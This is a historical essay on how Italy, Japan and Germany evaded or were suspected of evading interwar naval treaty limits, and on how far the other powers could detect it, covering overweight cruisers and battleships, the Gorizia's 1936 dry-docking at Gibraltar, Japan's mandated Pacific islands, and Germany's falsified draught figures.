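General Filippo Bonfiglietti designed the first two, the *Trento* and the *Trieste*, in 1923, and the navy ordered them after France began a pair of fast cruisers the next year. He gave priority to speed, with engines of 150,000 horsepower meant to drive the ships at 36 knots. To save weight, he made the side armour belt only 70 millimetres (2.8 inches) thick. Even so, the design came to about 10,340 long tons, 3 per cent over the limit. The finished ships probably weighed more. Fully loaded, they displaced 13,334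 tons, including 2,179 tons of oil. Without the oil and a few hundred tons of reserve feed water, the figure is about 10,900 tons.

While both ships were still on the slipways, officers began to doubt whether such thin armour was any use in battle. They asked for a ship with a 200-millimetre (7.9-inch) belt that kept the eight 8-inch guns and could make at least 32 knots. The *Trento* had no weight to spare for the thicker belt. Armour steel weighs about 7.85 tonnes per cubic metre. If a belt is 120 metres long and 4 metres high on each side of the ship, every extra 10 millimetres of thickness adds about 75 tonnes. Going from 70 millimetres to 200 would add nearly 1,000 tonnes, a tenth of the whole treaty allowance, even without thickening the deck or turrets.

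The designers of the next class, the Zaras, therefore looked for other ways to save weight. They cut the engines to 95,000 horsepower, with eight boilers instead of twelve and two propellers instead of four. They left out the torpedo tubes, lowered the deck over part of the hull and reduced the armour belt to 150 millimetres. The ships were still at least 1,300 tons over the limit. The naval command had already agreed that they could exceed it, and had told the designers to save what weight they could.

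The Italian navy could have built a legal cruiser with a thinner armor belt or fewer guns, but it chose to break the treaty. Senior leaders decided to make the Zaras overweight, whereas most of the excess weight in Japan's Myokos was unplanned.

| Class | Declared | Actual | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trento (two ships, completed 1928–29) | 10,000 | 10,340 as designed, perhaps 10,900 as built | 3–9% |
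| Zara (four ships, completed 1931–32) | 10,000 | 11,326–11,712 | 13–17% |
| Littorio (first two ships, completed 1940) | 35,000 | 39,900–40,700 | 14–16% |

All weights in the table are standard displacement in long tons.

The extra weight helped the Zaras more than it helped the Japanese cruisers, which floated too deep for their armour to protect them as intended. The Zaras carried about three times as much protection as the Trentos and were among the best-armoured cruisers of their day, although three of the four were lost at the Battle of Cape Matapan in 1941. A faction in the Italian navy still preferred speed and got the seventh ship, the *Bolzano*, built on the lines of the *Trento*.

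Italy had no limit on its total cruiser tonnage, so the excess broke only the limit on individual ships. Legally, this was more serious than it sounds, because the Washington treaty defined a new capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. On a strict reading, each Zara was an undeclared capital ship, and its whole tonnage should have counted against Italy's battleship total.

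### The *Gorizia* in dock

The *Gorizia*, the heaviest of the Zaras, joined the fleet in December 1931. In July 1936, at the start of the Spanish Civil War, the navy sent her to fetch Italian citizens from the port of Gijón. She put them ashore in France and went on to Kiel for a naval review and the sailing events of the Berlin Olympics. The British cruiser *Neptune* also attended the review, so British officers could already see the *Gorizia* across the harbour.

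She left Kiel on 19 August and reached Tangier five days later. That night, soon after she sailed for Italy, her forward aviation petrol tank exploded, causing serious damage. She turned back to Tangier and on 25 August crossed to the British naval base at Gibraltar for temporary repairs in dry dock. The work was finished by 9 September, so the British had the ship for up to two weeks.

It is hard to tell from the quay whether a ship is overweight, but a dry dock removes most of that uncertainty. Surveyors can read the draught marks at bow and stern as the ship comes in. Once the dock is empty, they can measure the part of the hull that is normally under water and work out what the ship weighed afloat.

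The surveyors would still have had to allow for fuel and water. A dockyard has good reason to ask what is in a ship's tanks, because it needs to know how her weight will rest on the blocks, but the Italians could have refused to answer or lied. Fully loaded, the *Gorizia* displaced 14,330 tons, about 2,600 more than her standard displacement. If she left Kiel with full tanks, she would have burned roughly 900 tons of oil in five days at cruising speed and arrived weighing about 13,400. Without a reliable answer, the surveyors could have made the assumption most favourable to Italy, that the tanks were still full, and subtracted the whole 2,600. That would have given 10,800 tons, 8 per cent over the limit. Using the true amount of fuel would have given 11,700.

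These figures are calculated from the ship's known dimensions and weights, because the usual accounts do not give the British figure. Flooding from the explosion could also have affected the draught readings, though surveyors in a dry dock could have seen where the water had come in. An excess of 1,700 tons was large enough to detect despite such errors. The officials who examined the ship concluded that she was heavier than 10,000 tons.

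### A finding without a complaint

The Washington treaty still had four months to run, but Britain lodged no formal complaint. Eger (2021) writes in *Warship Wednesday, July 21, 2021*, a post on a naval history blog, that dockyard and Royal Navy staff noticed and reported the excess weight, but that Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, never raised the matter with Rome. If that is right, he made no private protest either. However, Eger cites no source for this, and even if Eden did stay silent, the report may have stopped at the Admiralty and never reached him.

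Britain's reasons for staying silent are unknown. The accounts of the *Gorizia*'s visit quote no Admiralty or Foreign Office paper that explains the silence, and it is not clear that anyone decided to keep quiet. Some of the usual reasons governments let a violation pass may have applied in 1936, but choosing one would be guesswork.

The excess was small by British standards. The four Zaras together were about 6,000 tons over the limit, less than 2 per cent of the cruiser tonnage that the 1930 treaty allowed the British Commonwealth. It would have mattered more to France, whose fleet the ships were meant to fight. The accounts do not mention whether Britain told France about the finding. The small size of the excess also does not show that anyone in London considered it and decided it was tolerable.

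Weak detection cannot explain the silence. Western observers had only outlines and professional judgement to go on for Japan's cruisers, so a government could reasonably hesitate to accuse anyone. At Gibraltar, however, British officials could examine the hull itself, and because the three sister ships shared its basic design, the finding cast doubt on the whole class. An international inspectorate, had the treaty created one, would hardly have had better access.

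The examination at Gibraltar was the closest thing in the treaty period to an on-site inspection of a suspect warship, and it produced no visible result. The access was accidental, and one ship is a small sample. Stronger inspection powers would have made such findings more common, but would not by themselves have made any government act on them.

### The Littorio class

Italy's battleships were the larger violation, and the other powers had much less evidence of it. The Washington treaty let Italy and France each begin 70,000 tons of new capital ships in the late 1920s, while the other three navies observed their building holiday. The treaty's replacement table for Italy, reproduced by the online archive ibiblio, lists one ship of 35,000 tons for 1927 and another for 1929. In a note under the table, Italy reserved the right to divide its tonnage as it pleased but explicitly accepted that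 no ship could exceed 35,000 tons and that the total had to stay within the treaty.

The navy first planned to use this freedom to build small ships. A 1928 design called for three ships of 23,000 tons with six 15-inch guns each, so that two would always be ready for sea. The navy did not order them because money was short and it did not want to start an arms race with France. Then Germany began its *Deutschland* class, armed with 11-inch guns, and France responded with the two battleships of the *Dunkerque* class, which had eight 13-inch guns each. Italian designers then sketched ships of 18,000 tons, then 26,500, then 35,000 with 16-inch guns. The navy had no design for a 16-inch gun and did not want to wait for one, so it settled on nine 15-inch guns in a ship of about 40,000 tons.

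Italy laid down the *Littorio* and the *Vittorio Veneto* on 28 October 1934. At their declared 35,000 tons each, the two ships used up exactly the 70,000 tons Italy was allowed, so understating their tonnage hid breaches of both that allowance and the limit on a single ship.

Published figures for the *Littorio*'s standard displacement differ, partly because of confusion over units. Some lists give 40,724 metric tonnes, which is 40,081 long tons, while others give 41,377 long tons. But 40,724 long tons equals 41,377 metric tonnes, so the two figures are almost certainly the same weight with the units mixed up. Her true displacement was most likely 40,724 long tons, 16 per cent over the limit. Together, the two ships exceeded their declared weight by 10,000 to 11,000 tons, roughly the weight of a heavy cruiser.

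The *Littorio* exceeded her treaty limit by no greater a percentage than the *Gorizia*, but by more than three times as many tons. Her percentage excess was also close to the 17 per cent that, across a whole battle fleet, would have given Japan the strength its planners wanted. Italy had only two such ships in hand, so the comparison with a whole fleet is limited, but cheating on this scale was no longer trivial if a navy kept it up.

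Press reports abroad accepted the declared tonnage. On the eve of the keel-laying, the naval correspondent of *The Times* stated that the ships would be of 35,000 tons, the treaty limit, and would carry 16-inch guns, according to *Sea Terror*, a cable from London in a New Zealand newspaper digitised by Papers Past. In fact the ships were heavier and their guns smaller. The 16-inch figure may have come from the plan that the Italian navy had dropped. The correspondent also credited the ships with at least 26 knots and thought that no existing British battleship could catch them or fight them on equal terms. Those claims might have raised doubts about the tonnage, because Britain's own *Nelson*, at 34,000 tons, carried nine 16-inch guns but could make only 23 knots. The newspaper report does not show what the Admiralty believed, and Admiralty constructors may have been more sceptical.

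The British could not have settled the matter by measuring draught, as they did at Gibraltar, because neither battleship was afloat until the summer of 1937, after the Washington treaty had expired. While the limit was in force, the excess existed only in drawings, steel orders and half-built hulls in Italian yards. An attaché could have estimated the length and beam, but he would have needed the plans to prove the violation.

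Italy's obligations changed twice while the ships were under construction. The Washington limit still bound Italy when the keels were laid in 1934, so the ships violated it from the start. From January 1937 no treaty limited the size of Italian battleships, because Italy had not signed the London treaty of 1936. Italy acceded to that treaty in 1938, the same year Britain and the United States used its escalator clause to raise the ceiling to 45,000 tons. The higher limit would have allowed a new ship of the *Littorio*'s true weight.

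Italy still gained from cheating early. The two ships entered service in April and May 1940, a few weeks before Italy went to war. If Italy had waited until 1937 to begin 40,000-ton ships lawfully, and had built them at the same pace, they would have been ready in mid-1942. Legal 35,000-ton ships begun in 1934 would presumably have been ready in 1940 too, but with less armour, fewer guns or less speed. The Royal Navy could not examine a *Littorio* as it had examined the *Gorizia* until September 1943, when the two battleships reached Malta after Italy's surrender.

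## Japan's Pacific islands: a suspicion that could not be checked

From the late 1920s, American naval officers came to believe that Japan was secretly fortifying the central Pacific islands it had taken from Germany. They had no way to check, and they seem to have been wrong. Evidence that later emerged from Japanese records dates the first clear military works to 1940. Japan had guns, garrisons and airfields there by December 1941, which has made the earlier belief look better founded than it was. Foreign governments made the opposite mistake about ships, where they mostly accepted false declarations from Japan and Italy.

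### Two rules for two sets of islands

Japan had held the Caroline, Mariana and Marshall Islands since late 1914, as 1914-1918-online's *Japan's View on the South Sea Islands before the Great War* records. After the war it kept them under a League of Nations mandate. The League described this class of mandate as allowing the holder to govern the territory under its own laws, as part of its own country. In return, Japan had to keep the islands free of military and naval bases and fortifications.

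Japan had accepted a lower ratio in return for Article XIX of the Washington treaty, a separate rule that covered other islands. The article froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific as they stood on 6 February 1922. The full text is in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

| Islands | Rule | What it barred | What became of it |
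|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: the Kuriles, Bonins, Amami-Oshima, Loochoos (Ryukyus), Formosa (Taiwan) and Pescadores | Article XIX | New bases or fortifications, larger naval repair facilities, stronger coast defences | Lapsed with the treaty on 31 December 1936 |
| United States: the Philippines, Guam, the Aleutians and its other Pacific islands, except Hawaii and those close to the American, Alaskan and Panama Canal coasts | Article XIX | The same | The same |
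| British Empire: Hong Kong and its islands east of 110° east, except those of Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Article XIX | The same | The same |
| Japan's mandate: the Marianas, Palaus, Carolines and Marshalls | League Covenant, the mandate itself and a Japanese-American treaty of 1922 | Any military or naval base or fortification | Outlasted Japan's departure from the League in 1935 |

Article XIX did not name the mandated islands, and its clause on islands that Japan "may hereafter acquire" did not cover them, because Japan already held them in 1922. The omission was surely deliberate, because another agreement the powers signed the same day, on respecting one another's Pacific possessions, expressly mentioned the mandated islands. Later writers have often missed the distinction. The California State College at Los Angeles Foundation, in its 1968 study for ACDA, described the suspected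 works as a breach of Article XIX, although the article did not apply to those islands.

The two rules also differed in how hard they were to check. On Formosa, Japan could keep the fortifications it had in 1922 and replace worn-out guns. An observer who found a battery there would have had to know whether it was new, and the treaty contained no inventory of existing fortifications. In the mandated islands, batteries were banned altogether, so a single gun emplacement would have proved a violation. In principle, this made the mandate's ban one of the easiest rules of the period to verify, if somebody could visit.

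On 27 March 1933 Japan gave notice that it would leave the League, and it left two years later. *Japanese Defenses in the Marshalls*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the Second World War, holds that withdrawing unilaterally did not release Japan from its duty to keep the islands unfortified. Japan could not easily argue otherwise, since it meant to keep the islands and had said it would contest any attempt to take the mandate away. The United States had never joined the League and relied on its own treaty with Japan, which contained the same ban. Japan's notice to the League did not cancel that treaty.

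Japan's notice ending the Washington treaty meant that from January 1937 Japan could lawfully fortify Formosa or the Bonins, and the United States could fortify Guam or the Philippines. Of the islands in the table, only the mandated ones still had to stay unfortified, but the League could not enforce the ban.

### How the belief took hold

American naval officers had disliked Article XIX from the start, according to the ACDA study. The article stopped the United States from building up the western Pacific bases that its fleet would need in a war with Japan. If Japan was meanwhile arming the islands on the fleet's route, the United States had given up strengthening its bases for nothing.

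The fear was reasonable because the mandated islands lie between Hawaii and the Philippines, and a fleet crossing directly would have to pass among them. In January 1936 The Spectator's *Japan's Island Wall* described a barrier of islands from the Kuriles to the equator, and even claimed that American ships could reach Asia only with Japan's permission. It assumed that the northern half was fortified and asked whether the southern half, the 1,400 islands of the mandate, was too.

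Rumours that Japan was fortifying the islands began in the late 1920s. According to the ACDA study, the attachés in Tokyo could not investigate them because Japan admitted no naval observers to the islands and only a few civilians. The study describes this general refusal but not individual requests. The Army history adds that Japan closed most of the islands to foreign visitors after 1935.

The League had no more success by asking Japan. Its Mandates Commission, which nominally supervised the mandates, repeatedly pressed Japan to explain its building work. *Mandated Islands*, a London cable printed in a New Zealand newspaper in February 1936, reported that Japan had said only in general terms that it was improving harbours. The answer left the commission suspicious. A harbour improved for copra schooners can also shelter destroyers, so even a true answer could not have settled much without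 details.

The islands were not completely closed. Willard Price, the American journalist who wrote *The Spectator*'s article, had just finished a four-month visit when the cable appeared. But a government could not base its war plans on one civilian's travels, because he might have missed a battery and Japan could choose which islands he saw.

The secrecy itself then became evidence of fortification. *British Naval Heritage in Micronesia*, a university web page on the islands' naval history, says, plausibly, that the secrecy fuelled fear of Japanese bases. How much Japan's refusal to admit visitors should have counted as evidence depends on how likely it was to refuse even if it had nothing to hide. Suppose an American officer thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Japan was fortifying the islands, and a 95 per cent chance that it would keep visitors out if it was. If he thought there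 was only a 20 per cent chance that it would keep them out if it was not, the closure should have raised his estimate of fortification to 83 per cent. If he thought that chance was 70 per cent, his estimate should have risen only to 58 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but the second assumption looks closer to the truth. Japan was secretive about most naval matters in these years. In 1938, for example, it rejected American, British and French proposals to exchange information on shipbuilding. Some of that secrecy hid violations, but much of it was habit. Japan also governed the islands as its own territory, and few navies of the time invited a likely enemy to inspect such places.

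Japan had a military reason to refuse visits even if it had not fortified the islands. If American planners feared that the islands were full of guns and aircraft, they might avoid the direct route to the Philippines. A visit that found neither would have removed that fear. There is no direct evidence that Japan reasoned this way, but the possibility makes its secrecy weaker evidence that it had fortified the islands.

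### What Japan built, and when

Japan did build on the islands in the 1930s. The Army history dates the main programme from 1934 and lists runways, seaplane ramps, wireless and weather stations, direction finders and lighthouses. In 1935 Japan completed a seaplane base on Saipan, in the Marianas. Captain Yoshida Hidemi, a naval officer closely involved in the building, later testified for the defence at the Tokyo war crimes tribunal, describing the works as "cultural and industrial facilities" for trade and safe navigation.

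Most of these installations had both civilian and military uses. A ramp could serve mail planes or naval patrol aircraft, and a direction finder could help merchant ships as well as submarines. The mandate barred bases and fortifications but did not bar runways. Whether a runway counted as part of a base depended on who had ordered it, what was stored beside it and who would use it, and nobody could have established any of that from an aerial photograph.

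The records for 1940 are much less ambiguous. That year the navy's secretariat set aside 4.6 million yen, about $1.1 million, for lighthouses in the Palaus, Carolines and Marshalls. The items included barracks, command posts, ammunition stores and lookout stations, but no towers, searchlights or foghorns. Japan was disguising military works as civilian ones, which violated the mandate under any reading.

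The scale then grew quickly. The navy had formed a Fourth Fleet late in 1939 to defend the islands, but it existed largely on paper for most of 1940. Between mid-November 1940 and the end of May 1941, the government voted 49.5 million yen for airfields and seaplane bases. This was more than ten times the lighthouse money and about 70 per cent of all its spending on the islands' defences. Four gun batteries reached the Marshalls in March 1941 with orders to build their own positions. More guns and garrisons followed that autumn, shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

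The prosecution at Tokyo dated its strongest evidence to the same period. In *Prepared Statement and Report*, his evidence to the tribunal, Admiral James Richardson presented a Japanese map of Wotje, an atoll in the Marshalls, dated 10 August 1940. American troops had captured the map in 1944. His aerial photographs from January 1942 showed two three-gun batteries, more than fifty buildings and two runways, the longer of them over a mile. He concluded that Japan had been fortifying Wotje before the middle of 1940 and perhaps throughout that year.

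The prosecution witness may have dated the works on Wotje slightly too early. He took the map as a record of what stood on the atoll in August 1940, but according to the Army history, the first defence troops arrived only in the spring of 1941 and the guns went into position in the latter part of that year. The map may have shown planned works along with finished ones. Either way, he had captured documents and every reason to find an early start, yet he did not date the fortification of Wotje to the 1920s or the mid-1930s.

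Richardson had stronger evidence that bases existed by late 1941. The Combined Fleet's war order of 5 November 1941 listed fifteen supply bases, eight of them in the mandated islands, with rations there for 36,000 people a month. Stores on that scale imply many months of preparation. Prosecutors also produced a January 1937 record of Japan's Privy Council allowing naval officers to serve as administrators of the islands. This suggests that the navy's interest in the islands was growing well before the war, but it does not show that anyone was mounting guns there.

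Most of the apparent conflict between the two postwar American studies comes from a difference in dates. The ACDA study says that Japanese records did not bear out the rumours of the late 1920s and 1930s. The Army history says that the evidence "amply justifies the suspicion" of the late 1930s. But its proof of fortification comes from 1940 and 1941, more than ten years after the rumours started, and it leaves open how much military building Japan had done before then.

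Both verdicts need qualifying. The ACDA study was too favorable to Japan on tonnage, and its conclusion about the islands leaves out the runways and seaplane ramps of the 1930s, which Japan may well have built with war in mind. The Army history treats construction in 1940 as proof of earlier suspicions. It also calls that construction a breach of the Washington treaty, which did not name these islands and had already expired.

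The state of the defences in 1944 is a further reason to doubt that Japan began fortifying the islands early. Kwajalein had been the headquarters for the Marshalls since August 1941, yet American engineers who examined its main island after the landing in February 1944 found the prepared defences "surprisingly weak". The Japanese had expected an attack on other atolls and armed those more heavily, so Kwajalein is not a fair sample of the whole group. Even so, a decade of secret fortification should have left stronger defences at the headquarters.

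On this evidence, the belief that Japan had armed the islands in the 1920s was very probably wrong. Between 1934 and 1939, Japan appears to have built facilities it could quickly convert to military use, but nobody has shown that it installed guns or built forts. The suspicion that Japan was arming the islands was correct from 1940 onward.

### The cost of a false alarm

The ACDA study argues that the belief in secret forts helped convince American officials that Japan would not honour any commitment. But the suspicion did not lead the United States to denounce the treaties or, for most of the period, even to build as many ships as they allowed.

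The study's only example is the United States' decision, on the first day of the war, to drop the 1936 rules protecting merchant ships from submarines. This is weak evidence, because a page earlier the study gives a sufficient military reason for the decision, which is that Japan's long supply lines were an excellent target for American submarines. The American navy would probably have done the same even if it had fully trusted Japan until 7 December 1941. The general claim is still plausible, because people who think a partner is cheating on one promise tend to discount its others. But by the 1930s Japan's conduct in China had given Americans plenty of separate reasons for distrust, and nobody can say how much suspicion about the islands added.

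Fear of the islands also affected strategy. Campbell (1942), in *Japan's Mandate in the Southwestern Pacific*, an article in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, called it common knowledge that the probability of strong bases there had kept the United States from reinforcing the Philippines by the direct route. The bases did exist by the time of the war, so this caution was not a mistake. But six months after Pearl Harbor, Campbell still wrote of them as a probability. The belief that there were probably strong bases could also have kept the United States from using the route in 1935, when there may have been none.

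American officers also misdirected their suspicion. They suspected the islands because they could not see them, but were less suspicious of Japan's cruisers, which exceeded the treaty's weight limit. They could see the cruisers but had no way to measure their weight.

According to the ACDA study, American officers at first scorned any system of inspection but gradually changed their minds because of the islands. In 1936 inspectors would have seen runways, ramps and harbour works, and probably no guns. That would have dispelled the rumour about forts without showing what the runways were for. By late 1940, a year before the war, they might have found barracks and ammunition stores at the sites of supposed lighthouses. A single visit in the 1930s would have given false comfort by then, so inspectors would have had to keep coming back.

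Japan would have gained from such visits while it was keeping its word, because it had no other way to prove that the islands were unarmed. Once it decided to arm them, it had reason to keep inspectors out, so if it could withdraw the right of entry at will, it would probably have done so around 1939 or 1940. Ending yearly inspections would have given the Americans a much clearer warning than never having allowed them.

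Inspecting the islands might not have reassured everyone. The ACDA study concludes that the reports of Allied inspectors in Germany and of military attachés, taken together, were remarkably accurate about German violations. Yet French intelligence consistently overestimated both the number and the quality of the forbidden weapons, which hardened France against revising the Versailles treaty until 1935.

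## Germany's understated warships and the agreement of 1935

Unlike Japan, which told foreigners as little as it could about its islands, Germany agreed to report the dimensions and weight of its new ships to the British Admiralty. It did so from 1935, but falsified the weight and draught. The battleships *Scharnhorst* and *Bismarck* were both about a fifth heavier than Germany declared. A table the Allies captured from the German navy's files proves this, because it lists each ship's true weight alongside the weight reported to London.

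### The Deutschland class

The Treaty of Versailles, imposed on Germany in 1919, let it keep six old battleships and replace each after twenty years with a ship of up to 10,000 tons. The Allies expected this limit to allow only coast-defence ships. But the treaty itself did not limit the new ships' guns, and German designers produced a long-range raider with diesel engines and six 11-inch guns, which the British called a pocket battleship. Germany built three between 1929 and 1936, the *Deutschland*, the *Admiral Scheer* and the *Admiral Graf Spee*.

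Germany stated that all three Deutschland-class ships kept to 10,000 tons. Their true standard displacements were about 10,600, 11,550 and 12,340 long tons, so the excess grew from 6 per cent in the first ship to 23 per cent in the third. The Allied inspectors had left Germany before it laid the first keel, so other navies had to judge the ships from outside. The official figure was plausible because the builders welded more than 90 per cent of each hull instead of riveting it, which saved 15 per cent of its weight. In 1937 the *Graf Spee* attended the British naval review for the coronation of George VI, where any officer could look at her. Her extra 2,340 tons made her float about three feet deeper, but fuel and stores could change her draught by five feet, which could hide the difference.

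When the Allies learned what Germany was designing, they tried to stop it. Germany offered to give up the first ship if it could join the Washington treaty with 125,000 tons of capital ships. Britain and the United States were willing to make concessions, but France refused any change to the Treaty of Versailles. In 1935 Britain agreed to a much higher tonnage without France.

### The terms of 1935 and 1937

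Hitler renounced the military limits of Versailles in March 1935 and demanded equality with the other European powers, but he soon settled for less at sea. According to the California State College at Los Angeles Foundation, he told his delegation to London to discuss nothing until Britain had accepted a ratio of 100 to 35 between the British and German fleets. The British accepted because they badly wanted to discuss limits on individual ships.

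The two governments set out the terms on 18 June in an *Exchange of notes between the United Kingdom and Germany* (1935), which called the arrangement "permanent and definite". Germany would limit its fleet to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's total naval strength, whatever other powers built. In principle, the percentage applied to each category of warship separately, so Germany could not put its whole allowance into one type.

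Versailles had allowed Germany no submarines. The 1935 agreement gave it the right to as much submarine tonnage as the whole Commonwealth, provided that its total fleet stayed within 35 per cent of the Commonwealth's. Germany undertook not to exceed 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage unless it decided that circumstances required more, in which case it would first give notice and hold a "friendly discussion". Forty-five per cent of the 52,700 tons that the 1930 treaty allowed Britain was about 23,700 tons.

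Thirty-five per cent of Britain's 525,000 tons of capital ships was 183,750 tons, more than the Washington treaty allowed France. Weapons and Warfare puts the whole fleet allowed to Germany at five capital ships, two aircraft carriers, twenty-one cruisers and sixty-four destroyers, plus submarines.

The 1935 notes set no maximum size for a single ship. A second agreement, on 17 July 1937, did so by bringing Germany under rules like those of the 1936 London treaty. It adopted that treaty's 35,000-ton limit on battleships, yearly exchange of building programmes and four months' notice of large ships. Either side could exceed the limits if it went to war, if another power built a larger ship, or if its security required it, but it had to notify the other. Erich Raeder, who commanded the German navy until 1943, had to account for the agreement at his trial, where his lawyer went through these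 terms; the transcript is in the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* (1946).

Germany had laid down the *Bismarck* a year earlier, in July 1936, so her extra tonnage did not break an Anglo-German limit on individual ships when construction began. The false declaration was still a breach from the start, because Britain needed true weights to know whether Germany was keeping to its 35 per cent limit.

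### Why the Admiralty wanted the agreement

Civilians started most interwar arms control, and officers resisted it. The 1968 ACDA study found only two exceptions, an American general at the Paris peace conference and the British Admiralty in 1935. According to the study, the admirals had little interest in disarmament. They wanted to regulate a likely enemy's shipbuilding, avoid a race in numbers and get reliable information about what Germany was building.

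Historians have disagreed about whether this was sensible. Hall (2009), in *The Foreign Policy-Making Process in Britain, 1934–1935*, notes that some saw the agreement as the beginning of appeasement and others as an attempt to win Hitler's favour, but finds none of the existing explanations complete. Joseph Maiolo, in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933–39*, argues that the Admiralty's enthusiasm was far more rational than earlier studies had suggested.

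The ratios support Maiolo. Under the Washington treaty Japan had 60 per cent of Britain's capital-ship tonnage. If Germany stayed at 35 per cent, the two together would have 95 per cent, and Britain could just match both. Applying the percentage by category also pushed Germany towards building a smaller version of the Royal Navy, the kind of opponent the Royal Navy was best equipped to fight. Britain could not keep Germany at the Versailles level without using force, so it gave up little that it could still have enforced.

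Germany did not give up much either. The ACDA study points out that Germany would have needed many years to build beyond 35 per cent, with or without a treaty. In return Hitler ended his diplomatic isolation and weakened the cooperation between Britain and France.

The Admiralty's wish for information was the aim most exposed to cheating, because the agreement obliged Germany to send figures but gave Britain no way to check them. If Germany had filled its allowance with ships that were all 20 per cent heavier than declared, it would have had 42 per cent of Britain's capital-ship tonnage instead of 35. Germany and Japan, which had 60 per cent, would together have had 102 per cent of Britain's tonnage.

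### What Germany declared

The *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* began as two more pocket battleships. Raeder testified that he asked Hitler in June 1934 for better protection and a third gun turret. Hitler did not want to endanger the coming talks with Britain, so he approved only 18,000 to 19,000 tons. The navy already knew that a third turret would bring the ships to 25,000 or 26,000 tons. Raeder's handwritten note of the meeting, which the prosecution used against him, is about keeping the true displacement secret. He told the court that navies customarily announced new designs as late as possible.

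After the agreement, Germany's naval attaché in London, Captain Erwin Wassner, told the Admiralty that the two ships would each have a standard displacement of 26,000 tons, a waterline length of 226 metres, a beam of 30 metres and a draught of 7.5 metres (Warshipsresearch, 2025). He said the keels were laid on 14 February 1934, but Navypedia, an online warship reference, gives May 1935. The earlier date probably refers to the abandoned design.

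The captured table, dated 18 February 1938 and reproduced in the Harvard Law School Library's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938), confirms Wassner's figures. The *Scharnhorst* actually displaced 31,300 tons and drew 8.55 metres. The *Bismarck*, listed under her contract letter F, displaced 41,700 tons, not the 35,000 Germany had notified. Later design histories agree closely. NavWeaps gives the *Bismarck* 41,673 long tons. Navypedia gives the *Scharnhorst* 31,053 tons but does not specify whether these are long tons or metric tonnes, which differ by less than 2 per cent.

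| Ship | Declared weight | True weight | Excess | Declared draught | True draught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deutschland* | 10,000 | 10,600 | 6% | – | 5.78 m |
| *Admiral Graf Spee* | 10,000 | 12,340 | 23% | – | 5.80 m |
| *Scharnhorst* | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% | 7.50 m | 8.55 m |
| *Bismarck* | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% | 7.90 m | 8.69 m |
| *Admiral Hipper* | 10,000 | about 14,000 | about 40% | – | – |

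All weights in the table are standard displacement in long tons.

The evidence is weakest for the heavy cruiser *Admiral Hipper*, because the captured table does not include her. Germany declared her at 10,000 tons. Reference works usually put her at about 14,000, and some give more than 16,000, which probably includes part of her fuel. Even 14,000 tons exceeds the declared figure by 40 per cent, more than twice the excess of any Japanese or Italian heavy cruiser as built. The agreement allowed Germany 35 per cent of the British allowance for 8-inch cruisers, or about 51,400 tons. The five ships of the class that Germany laid down would have fitted within that limit at 10,000 tons each, but at 14,000 they would have totalled 70,000. Germany completed only three.

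Germany's battleships stayed within their total tonnage limit. The two *Scharnhorsts* and two *Bismarcks* were declared at 122,000 tons but actually came to 146,000. The three pocket battleships were declared at another 30,000, which Raeder corrected at his trial to about 34,000, in effect admitting that they were overweight too. On the true figures, Germany was still 3,750 tons below its allowance of 183,750, which supports Raeder's claim that it did not exceed the limit before the war. But its declared tonnage left 31,750 tons, nearly enough for a fifth battleship, so Germany could have laid one down without arousing suspicion about the total, even though its allowance was almost used up.

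### Hiding weight below the waterline

A ship's weight in long tons follows from its dimensions in feet:

displacement = length × beam × draught × block coefficient ÷ 35

A ship's block coefficient is the share of a box with her waterline length, waterline width and draught that the underwater hull fills. Dividing the box's volume in cubic feet by 35 gives the weight of seawater it would hold in long tons. The *Bismarck* was about 792 feet long and 118 feet wide at the waterline. She weighed 41,673 tons at a draught of 28.5 feet, which gives a block coefficient of about 0.55.

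If the *Bismarck*'s hull filled 67 per cent of the rectangle around it at the waterline, each extra foot of draught added about 1,790 tons of displacement (792 × 118 × 0.67 ÷ 35). Loading figures in NavWeaps confirm the assumption. Between her standard condition and her design load, the ship took on 3,529 tons and sat 1.97 feet deeper, which is also about 1,790 tons a foot.

To pass the *Bismarck* off as a 35,000-ton ship, Germany had to hide nearly 6,700 tons. It could have done this by understating her draught by 3.7 feet. To hide the same tonnage by falsifying only her length or beam, it would have had to declare her 127 feet too short or 19 feet too narrow. An attaché could have discovered either of those lies from a good photograph, from the size of the slipway or dock, or by pacing along the quay, but he could not have seen that the draught was understated.

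The captured table reflects this choice. It gives one length and one beam for each ship, but both actual and notified figures for draught and displacement.

The *Bismarck*'s false figures were not quite consistent. A draught that matched 35,000 tons would have been about 24.8 feet, but Germany declared 7.90 metres, or 25.9 feet. Understating the draught by 2.6 feet accounts for only about 4,700 of the hidden tons. To make up the other 2,000, the declared hull had to be more slender than the real one, with a block coefficient of 0.51, close to that of a fast cruiser. This was unusual for a battleship but possible, and nobody could disprove it without the hull lines or an inspection in dry dock. The *Scharnhorst*'s figures were more consistent. Understating her draught by 3.4 feet accounts for about 4,800 of her 5,300 hidden tons.

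Even a foreign officer who could read the *Bismarck*'s draught marks might have mistaken her for a 35,000-ton ship. Between standard and full load she gained about 7,500 tons and sank 4.2 feet. A ship of the same shape that displaced 35,000 tons at standard load would have drawn about 29 feet when fully loaded, slightly more than the *Bismarck* drew with no fuel at all. To detect the excess, the officer would have had to see her nearly full, when she drew almost 33 feet, and to know roughly how much oil she could carry. Nobody had that chance while the agreement was in force, because Germany launched her only in February 1939 and did not finish her until 1940.

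### How the Admiralty read the figures

According to Weapons and Warfare, Germany told Britain in July 1936 that the *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons and have a draught of 26 feet, which matches the captured table. Because the draught was so shallow, the Director of Naval Construction concluded that Germany had designed the ship for the Baltic, where the likely enemy was Russia. Germany had falsified the draught to hide the ship's weight, but this also made the ship look less dangerous to Britain.

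His explanation was partly right, because the Germans had wanted a ship with a shallow draught. Raeder testified that the mouths of the Elbe, the Weser and the Jade were too shallow for deep ships at all states of the tide, so the designers had made the new battleships broad to reduce their draught. But those rivers flow into the North Sea, and a ship shallow enough to clear them could still reach the Atlantic.

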